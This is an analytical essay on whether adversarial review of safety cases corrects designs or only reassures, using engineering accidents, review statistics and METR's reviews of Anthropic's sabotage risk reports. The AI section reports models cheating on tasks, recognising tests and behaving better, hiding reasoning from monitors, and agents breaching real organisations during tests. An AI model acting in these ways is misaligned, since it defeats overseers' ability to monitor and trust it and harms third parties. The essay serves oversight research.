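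*Redundant Automation Monitoring* studied people who watched an automated system for failures. Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the combined results of a team were no better than those of one person. When participants who shared the task expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as carefully as people working alone, and the teams did better than individuals.

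This suggests an easy precaution, which is to have the author submit her own list of doubts before the review starts, so that everyone can later see which problems she found and which she left to the challenger. The challenger at least has less reason to slacken than the partners in the experiment, who had identical jobs, because he gets credit for what the author misses.

Two of Rae and Alexander's accidents show how reviewers in a chain can come to rely on one another's work. In one, Thales, which designed the Boeing 787's battery system, based its analysis on GS Yuasa's figures. Boeing then used Thales's work in its own analysis, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the result after all three companies had found the batteries safe. This must have looked like a lot of support to the FAA, but it all depended on a few early tests.

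In the Australian programme, the government department hired the consultants Minter Ellison to help with its risk assessment. The consultants later said they had only run a process in which the department identified the risks, while department officials said they had hired the consultants as the experts. The minister was told of a "comprehensive risk assessment", but the resulting risk register left out training and workplace safety. A similar confusion over roles left the Nimrod without a proper reviewer. A named challenger with a duty to produce objections would have found it harder to say that finding the risks was someone else's job.

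### Safety clutter

Reviews also produce paperwork, which tends to stay. Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate in the name of safety without making operational work safer. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, quotes their 2018 definition. Clutter grows when organisations duplicate safety activities, apply them too widely or specify them in too much detail. It takes time from useful work and makes people cynical, so they comply only on the surface.

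AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that building firms easily add requirements, particularly after an accident, but struggle to remove them. Firms often apply a rule written for one serious event to work where that risk doesn't exist. One safety coordinator described a generic policy that no longer matched what people did but was "still there".

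A safety case can grow in the same way. Every closed challenge may add a paragraph, a training module or an annual audit. An author gets credit for adding an answer but could get into serious trouble for deleting one that later turns out to matter. After ten years the pump's case may be full of answers to objections about parts the company no longer uses. A new challenger with two weeks to read it will spend much of that time on those answers, so a thorough review this year can make the next one weaker.

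Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may help prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. If so, people want some safety work for those other purposes, and pointing out that it prevents no injuries won't get rid of it.

These findings come from ordinary safety management, so we can only infer that adversarial reviews of safety cases would have the same effect. Useless documents are also hard to identify in advance. The record of a rejected objection might go unread for nine years and then keep an engineer from removing a clamp whose purpose everyone has forgotten.

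### What a defensive answer can still do

Defenders of compulsory challenge can accept much of this and still argue that the author's answer matters more than her state of mind. Even a purely defensive answer takes work, which may expose a gap. Rae and Alexander agree that trying to prove that a design meets its requirements can reveal bugs or ambiguities. In the invented infusion pump review, the author's reply that the alarm was louder than a television was purely defensive but specific enough to dispute, and the dispute led to the home tests that exposed the problem.

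The 787 batteries are an example of what was lost without such a challenge. American accident investigators found that the safety assessment relied on an unstated assumption that overheating in one cell would not spread, and included no engineering reasons for it. Several independent reviews by Boeing's and the regulator's engineers did not catch this. A challenger who asked what happens when one cell overheats would probably have forced someone to write the assumption down and cite the nail test. Any later reader could then have asked about the test conditions. The investigators found that GS Yuasa had used a development version of the battery and not tested it at its maximum operating temperature.

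However, a record is only useful to people who go back and check it. After foam caused what was then the largest area of tile damage on a shuttle, NASA logged the problem as Integration Hazard Report 37, which despite its name appears to have been a single line in a hazard log, and closed it as an "accepted risk". A review before a later flight relied on that entry, and the review before Columbia's last flight relied on the earlier review. The slides and report for the middle review put the chance of losing foam from the relevant area at 1%, while the accident investigation put it at 10%. The 1% calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of the foam as flights with no loss. Anyone who reopened the calculation could have found these errors, but reviewers treated the previous answer as settled each time.

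The reply therefore holds when the answer contains something that could turn out to be false and someone other than the author checks it while the design can still change. "The alarm is louder than a television" qualifies, because anyone with a sound meter can test it. "The alarm complies with the relevant standard" may be equally true without helping the assessor judge whether a carer two rooms away would hear it. The author should also say beforehand what result would prove her wrong. Rae and Alexander note that the crew of Deepwater Horizon recorded the last pressure test as a pass, although it would have failed if they had applied the criteria strictly.

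## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments changed?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has let an outside organisation examine several of its written arguments about how dangerous those models are. The reviewers published their objections and described how Anthropic answered them. Public examples of people challenging a real safety case are rare, so this exchange is a good place to see whether outside review changed anything besides the document.

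### Why AI developers write safety cases

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that safety cases currently suit the most capable AI models better than fixed rules do. They reason that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would keep these models safe, that such rules would soon go out of date, and that developers know far more about their models than a regulator does.

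Sixteen companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for testing models for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards when needed. A safety case goes further, because the developer has to show that it followed its framework and also justify the framework itself.

Early AI safety cases mostly argue that the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm (an "inability argument"). Once a model is capable enough, its developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model wouldn't try to cause it. Buhl and colleagues admit that there were no well-established methods for supporting these other arguments, and that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry.

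Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The paper also criticises work on safety cases for alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) for rarely treating a safety case as a way to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

Buhl and colleagues propose that different parts of a company should write, review and stress-test each safety case. Outsiders could supply evidence, check a single point (for example by rerunning a test) or review the whole case. To reduce confirmation bias, a regulator could also receive a hostile review from a third party, or a risk case of the kind Clymer proposed.

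They warn that errors and confirmation bias may badly affect safety cases without a capable reviewer. But they treat outside review as a later goal, and recommend only that developers promise not to deploy future models until a safety case has passed internal review. They add that reviewers who are more independent, such as an ethics board, may know the models less well.

### The 2025 pilot

In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to promise an "affirmative case" about misaligned models once they passed a certain capability level. No model had reached it by the summer of 2025, so the company practised on Claude Opus 4, which was already in public use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Sabotage here means the model acting on its own in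 ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

They called the document a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not claiming to have met a target. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename military safety cases "Risk Cases" for a similar reason.

Anthropic arranged two reviews. One was by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had the same information as the report's authors, checked the facts and independently repeated some of the analysis. The team is close to a permanent in-house challenger, but it has the same employer as the authors. The other review was by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose METR, but *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, an account from Anthropic's side, says METR has no financial relationship with the company. METR therefore had no fee to lose, although it still depended on Anthropic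 for access.

METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, about two months before publication. It saw the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and samples of data from earlier tests (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, METR, 2025). It gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny.

One assumption concerned the reasoning that a Claude model writes out before it answers, which people or software can read for signs of bad intentions. This check becomes unreliable if training penalises the model for what it writes there, because the model may learn to leave the incriminating parts out. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

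This is the clearest example in these reviews of an outsider correcting a safety argument. People inside the company, not METR, discovered the training pressure. Like the programmers at BlackBerry QNX, they could find the problem once somebody asked a specific question about it.

METR counted six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of its review, and three significant and nine minor issues in the final version. It defines a significant issue as one that makes a claim meaningfully less certain without affecting the report's main conclusion. The difference between the counts isn't the exact number of issues fixed, because some of those in the final version were new.

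The main remaining disagreement was about reasoning that Opus 4 doesn't write down. METR thought the model could in theory pursue bad goals by something like instinct, and could recognise tests without mentioning it. METR considered this unlikely and agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk. The internal team also endorsed the conclusion.

Bowman and colleagues say they substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen. They also report changes to how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make the models' written reasoning easier to trust and monitor. However, they credit these changes to drafting the report as well as to both reviews, and don't separate the effects. The review could not have delayed the release of Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) noted that its policy did not yet depend on the report.

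### Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In its next sabotage report, Anthropic explained that it had planned to publish the report shortly after launching Claude Opus 4.6. METR began its review on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later, and received a revised report on 3 March. By the time METR finished, the model had been in public use for weeks.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two major disagreements. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. The second was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could not do. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

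The employees had not been unanimous at first. Three had said that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five, and all of them changed their minds. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

The five may have misunderstood the question, so it was reasonable to follow up with them. But if Anthropic didn't question the other 11 as closely, that would be confirmation bias in the narrow sense, like the pump author checking the sound meter only after a failed test. Someone who read only the report would have seen that 0 of 16 employees said yes. METR caught the problem by comparing that figure with the original answers, which were in another Anthropic document.

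METR also drew on its own measurements of the length of tasks that the models could complete, during which it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did. The comparison is rough because METR had not checked the two models in the same way, but it gave METR a reason to suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed other bad behaviour.

Some objections disappeared after Anthropic supplied more information in private. For example, Anthropic told METR that there were flaws in its test of how well the model can complete a suspicious task without attracting attention, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. This was a sensible response, because a flaw in one experiment is also evidence about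 how reliable the others are.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence, like the Nimrod's flying record, but Anthropic could collect it only by releasing the model first.

After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its list. Most concerned unclear claims or reasoning that Anthropic had not spelled out. METR had also recommended monitoring close to 100% of the company's internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool, up from about 10%. METR's account of the differences between the two versions mentions no change to the monitoring or the model.

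Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. A series of mildly critical reviews is less reassuring if the company could have suppressed a harsh one. But METR was free to say that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared.

### When the conclusion survives and the argument doesn't

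In one section of its separate Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) found the argument inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, in its view, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

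On the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not find that the report adequately supported the conclusion, even with Anthropic's planned changes.

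The verdict did not require Anthropic to repair the argument before releasing the model, as it would have in a regime where an upheld challenge blocks acceptance. By the time of the verdict, Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

A different exercise did lead to repairs. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the monitoring and security systems that Anthropic uses to supervise its AI agents, many of which are described in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. According to METR (2026), he found several new vulnerabilities, Anthropic has fixed some of them, and none severely undermined the sabotage report's major claims. He was testing the systems themselves, not reviewing the argument, but he got a list of safeguards to attack from the written argument.

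| METR's work | Did it precede the model's release? | View of the argument | View of the risk | Reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, 2025 | No | Mostly adequate | Agreed with Anthropic | Text, account of threats, training practices |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, 2026 | No | Several weak subclaims | Agreed with Anthropic | Text |
| Review of the automated research section, 2026 | No | Inadequate | Agreed, because of other evidence | Text changes planned |
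| Attack on monitoring systems, 2026 | No | Major claims not severely undermined | Not assessed separately | Some vulnerabilities fixed |

METR neither asked nor persuaded Anthropic to state a higher risk in any of these exchanges, perhaps because the models were not very dangerous. METR had its own measurements of what the models could do, so it wasn't relying only on Anthropic's claims. Reviews of three arguments with low-risk conclusions can't show what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release.

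There is less evidence from other developers. When Bowman and colleagues published the pilot in October 2025, they knew of no similar document from another frontier company. METR had used a similar list of assumptions with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5, but it was evaluating a model, not reviewing a complete safety case. Google DeepMind's framework mentions safety cases, but that doesn't show that an outsider has reviewed one.

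### What the 2026 incidents revealed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

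Two weeks later, Anthropic published a new Risk Report that raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as attributing the increase to the recent disclosures about cybersecurity tests. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty. Incidents therefore led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate, which METR's published objections had not done.

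It is harder to say whether the incidents contradicted anything METR had reviewed. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 rested on four general claims, including that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals and would find it very difficult to take ambitious harmful actions under Anthropic's safeguards. The breaches involved later models. A model that attacks a real company during a hacking test may also be pursuing the task it was given, without having dangerous goals. Anthropic extended the report's conclusions to similar future models, but it is unclear from the published reviews whether Opus 4.7 was one of them.

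The incidents do contradict a simpler assumption, that an agent in a test can't reach anything real. This assumption is not one of the four general claims, and METR didn't question it in its listed objections to the Opus 4.6 report. METR came closest when it noted the model's over-eagerness in some tasks and its tendency to acquire API keys (credentials for using other software), but those warnings concern the model's behavior, not whether the tests were sealed off. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic relied on the assumption in any safety argument or whether a reviewer questioned it in private.

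The public record doesn't show what, if anything, outside reviews of safety arguments have changed at OpenAI, because no published outside review identifies a safety argument that covered those agents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it evaluates AI models and wants to work inside the developers. But the point about timing is sound, and it applies even more strongly to METR's reviews, which Anthropic commissioned for models already in use.

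Anthropic's August report also revealed that a filter against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. METR was reviewing the sabotage and automated research arguments, so it had no reason to examine the filter. An outside review of one section can easily make readers overconfident in the whole report, which is a form of probative blindness.

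Other problems were closer to what METR had examined. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists among the report's topics an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and "quite a lot" of grading pressure on the models' written reasoning. The second is the same problem that came to light through METR's questions in 2025. If some of this pressure came after Anthropic changed its training, the correction didn't last.

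Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review the August report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, The Next Web reports. A model can read far more than a human reviewer can in two weeks. But the report covers whether models like Mythos 5 can be trusted, so its approval can't count as independent.

### Promises to let evaluators in

After the incidents, developers promised outsiders much closer access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him describing their role as verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of models and training processes. The first task is a compliance audit, and the last allows the evaluators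 to attack Anthropic's reasoning but does not require them to.

In October Anthropic began giving this access to a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. An evaluator present during a model's training could, in principle, object before the company has committed to anything.

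OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge as Amodei. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies committed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and an ordinary audit is enough to meet that commitment.

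Anthropic's own rules go somewhat further on written arguments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, says the company aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. Outside review is part of its plan for models that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. For those models, at least one reviewer must be expert, candid and "disinterested", which describes an independent assessor rather than an adversarial one.

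According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a role in the company's governance, has also been able since April to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This weakens management's control over who reviews its work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which covers the policy before that change, welcomed the Risk Reports but warned that they still relied largely on what the company chose to report about itself.

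Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. The criticism about authority is hard to answer, but the one about independence is less convincing as a description of METR's work so far. METR called Anthropic's argument inadequate and published the survey problem, which a reviewer afraid of offending Anthropic is unlikely to have done.

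Access also depends on whether employees feel able to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva, 2026, reposted from CNBC). Whoever is right, their former colleagues may hesitate to answer the kind of question that exposed the training pressure at Anthropic. The same report also raises the unsettled question of who will pay the evaluators.

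The proposal closest to an adversarial review of safety arguments comes from Apollo Research, an evaluator. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results. To falsify a claim, an evaluator has to look for evidence against it, which a compliance auditor need not do. But evaluators start from the developer's claims. If the developer had not claimed that "no agent in a test can reach a real system", nobody would try to falsify it unless an evaluator thought to add it.

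## How can one tell a review that corrects from one that only reassures?

A regulator or manager usually sees only a safety case review's final list of challenges, each marked "closed". The list looks much the same whether the challenger improved the product or only the wording of the safety case. To tell the difference, the reader needs to know what each challenge changed and how likely the challenger was to find a serious flaw if there was one.

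### What did each challenge change?

The simplest check is to sort the challenges by outcome. Five categories cover most of them.

| Outcome | Example from the infusion pump | What the reader should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| System changed | The company adds a pager for the carer | The new design, and a test of it |
| Claim narrowed | The company supplies the pump only to homes where a carer sleeps in the same room | Sales and training rules that enforce the limit |
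| New evidence gathered | The company tries the alarm in noisy homes | Results that did not exist when the challenger objected |
| Text reworded | The author describes the alarm test more clearly | The old and new wording |
| Challenge dismissed | The author produces the flow meter's existing calibration certificates | The reason, and who accepted it |

A challenge with several outcomes should go in the highest row that applies. Some will be hard to place. In the invented pump review, the author narrowed a subclaim about the clamp but left the main claim unchanged, and carers would have kept using the pump as before. That outcome belongs under "text reworded", because a narrower claim protects patients only if somebody uses the pump differently.

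The defeater card that Gohar and colleagues propose for recording doubts would be a good place to keep this information. It already has room for the severity of each doubt, the reviewer's expertise, the project stage, any disagreements and the remaining risk, so a company would only need to add a line for the outcome.

If every challenge ended in rewording or dismissal, the reader has reason to be suspicious, but not proof that the review failed. The pump may be safe. The author may have attacked her own design so thoroughly that the challenger had nothing left to find, or the challenger may have raised poor objections that deserved dismissal. After METR reviewed the Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report, the only reported changes were to the text, but METR also agreed that the risk was very low.

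The number of challenges on record also matters. Suppose that in a healthy review one challenge in ten leads to a design change (an invented figure). If the challenges were unrelated, a review with 12 of them would produce no design changes about 28% of the time (0.9^12), and a review with 60 would produce none about 0.2% of the time. Challenges are rarely unrelated, but a regulator who sees hundreds of them across many products and not one design change has a much better reason to worry than a manager with a single review.

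A record of many design changes can also mislead. A company that knows the regulator counts them can add a warning sticker after each challenge, or delay a change it had already planned until a challenger points out the need for it. The best follow-up is therefore to pick a few dismissed challenges at random and give them to an engineer with no stake in the product. The review was a formality if the engineer would have upheld half of them.

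### How much is a clean review worth?

A review that finds nothing serious is good evidence that the safety case is sound only if the challenger had high power, meaning a good chance of finding a serious flaw if there was one. The same is true of a countercase that fails.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 safety cases have a serious flaw. One reviewer catches a serious flaw half the time. Another, who shares the author's assumptions, catches it one time in ten. Assume for now that neither reports a serious flaw that isn't there.

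| | Catches half | Catches one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed cases caught | 150 | 30 |
| Flawed cases missed | 150 | 270 |
| Sound cases passed | 700 | 700 |
| All clean reviews | 850 | 970 |
| Share of clean reviews that hide a flaw | 18% | 28% |

Counting cases this way applies Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, and is equivalent to the formula for a failed countercase.

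The weaker reviewer's work only reduces the estimated chance of a flaw from 30% to 28%. A manager who mistakes him for the stronger reviewer will think the chance is 18%, so the review has made her judgement worse. Probative blindness can arise this way even when everyone is honest.

False alarms make a clean review even weaker evidence that a case is sound. If the weaker reviewer also alleges a serious flaw in one sound case in ten, he passes 630 sound cases and 270 flawed ones. Of the cases he passes, 30% are then flawed, the same share the manager assumed before the review. However many objections he writes, they don't help the manager tell flawed cases from sound ones, because he objects to both equally often.

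A second reviewer helps only if he would catch flaws the first would miss. If the risk of a remaining flaw is 18% after a clean review by someone who catches half the flaws, a second clean review by someone equally good lowers it to about 10% when the two reviewers' misses are unrelated, but leaves it at 18% when the second reviewer would miss exactly what the first one missed.

Putting these percentages into a safety case and comparing them with a pass mark would be a mistake. Graydon and Holloway's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods would give trustworthy results in practice. Most came with an illustrative example but no controlled test, and for nine of the twelve they found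 a case where the method gave an implausible answer. The calculation above is much less ambitious, but nobody knows the true value of q for a new product. The calculation is mainly useful for showing that a clean review means very little until someone has estimated d.

### Planting flaws

To estimate a reviewer's power to find flaws, an engineer outside the review can plant, say, ten flaws in a copy of the safety case and keep a list of them. If the reviewer finds five, his power is roughly 50%. The engineer then removes the rest before anyone relies on the document.

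Planting ten flaws in a safety case gives only a rough estimate of the share of flaws a challenger can detect. If the challenger finds five of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. If they find 25 of 50, it narrows to about 36% to 64%. Few safety cases could contain fifty planted flaws without becoming absurd, so a regulator would have to pool results from several reviews.

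A more serious objection comes from software testing, where Harlan Mills proposed planting defects in 1972. If testers find 7 of 10 planted defects and 14 real ones, they would estimate that they have found 70% of the real ones too, which makes 20 in all. John Musa and his co-authors replied that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997). If the testers had found only 35% of the real defects, there would be 40, and 26 would still be in the program.

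The same problem is likely in safety cases. A swapped test report is easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, but Leveson worries about omissions, so the most useful error to plant is an omission. The engineer could delete a known hazard, such as the kinked tube, from the hazard log and remove every claim and test that mentions it. A challenger who notices the omission has shown the ability that matters most.

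Flaws that people made by accident are even better tests. A company can give a new challenger an old safety case that passed its review and later proved to be wrong, provided the challenger doesn't know the case's history. The earlier cases for BlackBerry QNX's operating system, in which the company later found more than twenty problems, would be good test material.

A reviewer's chance of catching a flaw also depends on what kind it is. Someone might catch 80% of the contradictions in the text but only 10% of the missing hazards, and an average of the two would hide the weakness. Missing hazards are harder to find, partly because most reviewers, as *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes, know less about the system than its developers do. Even in ordinary software documents, where reviewers can read everything they are supposed to check, they found an average of 57% of defects, according to a literature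 review cited in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999).

### Comparing two reviewers

A company that doesn't want to plant flaws in a safety case can have two reviewers work separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many flaws there are in total. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many in the next catch already have marks.

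Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so, by the reasoning used for the European airspace case, his 10 should be about half of the total:

estimated total = (first reviewer's finds × second reviewer's finds) / shared finds = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four remain.

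The formula is unstable with small numbers and fails if the lists have nothing in common. El Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result. For this example it gives 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4.

Outside one category of the aircraft separation case, the two readers in the study by Greenwell and colleagues found ten and three fallacies, with none in common, so the simple capture-recapture formula would divide by zero. Chapman's version estimates a total of 43, but a single shared fallacy would have reduced that to 21. Greenwell and colleagues used two readers to get a fuller list, not to measure the readers, and one reader had more training in logic. The results show little more than that there were probably many more fallacies to find.

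### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the two reviewers find flaws independently of each other. Suppose the case with the estimated 20 flaws has ten more that neither reviewer could see, because both worked from a diagram that leaves them out. These ten would not change either reviewer's list, so the estimate would still be 20. The true total would be 30, and 14 flaws would remain instead of the four the company expected.

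El Emam and Laitenberger simulated a milder version of this, in which the hard defects can be found but rarely are. In one of their 48 scenarios, a document had 30 defects, 20 of them hard. Each of two inspectors had a 72% chance of finding any easy defect and an 8% chance of finding any hard one, so together they would find about 12 on average. The simple formula typically gave a total of 13, which is 57% too low, and Chapman's version did only slightly better. A manager would have concluded that the inspectors had missed one defect when they had missed about 18.

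When two reviewers mostly find the same easy defects, the large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything. So a long list of shared findings is reassuring only if the reviewers had different backgrounds and sources of information.

Reviewers with different specialities can cause the opposite error. If a nurse looks only at how families use the pump and a programmer looks only at the code, they may share almost no findings even if they have found most of the flaws, and the estimate will be far too high. El Emam and Laitenberger therefore advise against having the two inspectors look for different things. That advice is sensible for estimating how many defects remain but bad for finding hazards, because a nurse and a programmer will notice more between them than two programmers. A project could meet both needs, at twice the cost, by using two pairs of reviewers, with the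 members of each pair looking for the same kind of problem.

Tests on real documents also found low estimates. Briand and colleagues used requirements documents with known defects, including a 17-page document for a cash machine that had 29 defects. Professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read the documents separately. For every possible combination of readers, the researchers estimated the number of defects from the readers' lists and compared it with the known number. The typical estimate was too low, and much too low with two or three readers. The researchers advised against using the method with fewer than four. With four or five readers, the best models had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

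Two of the same researchers, El Emam and Laitenberger, later took a more favourable view of using just two inspectors. They were now asking whether a document needs another inspection rather than how many defects remain, and a poor estimate of the number can still lead to the right decision. In their simulations, Chapman's formula usually led to better decisions than the normal practice of never inspecting again. But those decisions were often right less than 70% of the time, and the researchers called the results "not fully satisfying".

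An organisation with good records can correct for some of the error. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) improved the estimate by adding a factor based on earlier experience. However, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that software researchers had mostly evaluated the method, and that experience of applying it was still needed. Safety arguments are probably harder than requirements documents, since people often disagree about whether something is a flaw at all. A regulator with two reviewers should treat the estimate as a minimum, looking again if it suggests that four flaws remain but not stopping just because it suggests none.

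### Rival theories of what a review does

These checks assess a single review. They can't show whether requiring adversarial review makes products safer, because even a good review may come too late or take money from something more useful.

Researchers have the same problem with safety cases as a whole. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes the evidence for the value of safety cases as weak. The main earlier study of whether they work relied on published literature and on interviewees' accounts of their own experience. The three researchers consider reports of successful projects little more than detailed anecdotes. All three work at the University of York, where much of the method began, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. They also say that the evidence is poor for most other safety activities, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean safety cases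 are useless.

They argue that researchers should compare a safety case with the alternatives and ask when, where and how it helps, rather than whether safety cases work at all. Writing a safety case always has some effect, if only by using money that would otherwise have gone to other safety work, so researchers would learn very little from a study that only rules out "no effect".

Explaining the "how" takes what they call a process theory, which sets out the steps between an activity and its result. They want researchers to write down several rival theories, some quite negative about safety cases, and look for observations that fit one better than another. This is especially useful where accidents are rare, because researchers can check the early steps without waiting for one. A result might also add a condition to a theory. In one of their hypothetical examples, a benefit appears only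 when a safety case's authors expect a regulator to review it rigorously.

Adversarial review corrects when an author who expects a challenge looks for hazards sooner and the company changes the design. It only reassures when the author just prepares better answers. The safety case should become more persuasive either way, so researchers can't tell correction from reassurance by grading the document.

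### A study that could separate them

Habli and colleagues sketch a study of airborne software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the records required by an aviation software standard. Surveys, interviews and observation would show how well engineers understood the way software failures contribute to hazards. The long-term outcome would be the number of software-related safety events over five years of operation.

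A study of adversarial review could borrow this design. Researchers would recruit projects of one type, such as infusion pumps, and sort them into groups of three matched for size, novelty, risk and the developer's experience. A lottery would then assign each project in a group to one of these conditions:

- early challenge, starting before the author has chosen her tests
- late challenge, after she has finished the safety case
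- the same number of paid hours spent on extra hazard analysis, with no challenger

The third condition matters because any project might improve with another engineer for two months. That condition would also directly test Leveson's alternative.

The researchers would record every safety-related design change before release. Engineers who didn't know which condition a project was in would judge whether each change removed a credible hazard, which would give little weight to changes such as added warning stickers. At release, a separate team would spend the same number of hours searching each product for hazards, and the researchers would add any hazards reported during five years of use. The researchers would also ask the managers, before and after the review, to estimate the chance that a serious hazard remained.

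| | If review corrects | If review only reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Useful design changes | More than with extra hazard analysis | No more, and perhaps fewer |
| Hazards found later | Fewer | As many or more |
| Managers' confidence | Rises where few hazards remain | Rises whether or not hazards remain |

The results could easily be mixed. If challenge corrected safety cases only when it came early, and otherwise just reassured, that would fit the accountability experiments well, and a regulator would know to send the challenger in early.

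Such a study would be expensive. Suppose that the separate team and later users find an average of two serious hazards per product after extra hazard analysis, and that early challenge would halve this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need about 24 projects in each condition, or 72 in all. If early challenge only reduced the average to 1.5, it would need about 110 per condition. Both figures assume that hazards turn up independently and that projects differ only by chance, so the real numbers would be higher, although good matching would limit the increase. Accidents are too rare to be a practical outcome measure. If one product in 100 had a serious accident and early challenge halved that rate, the study would need about 4,700 products per condition.

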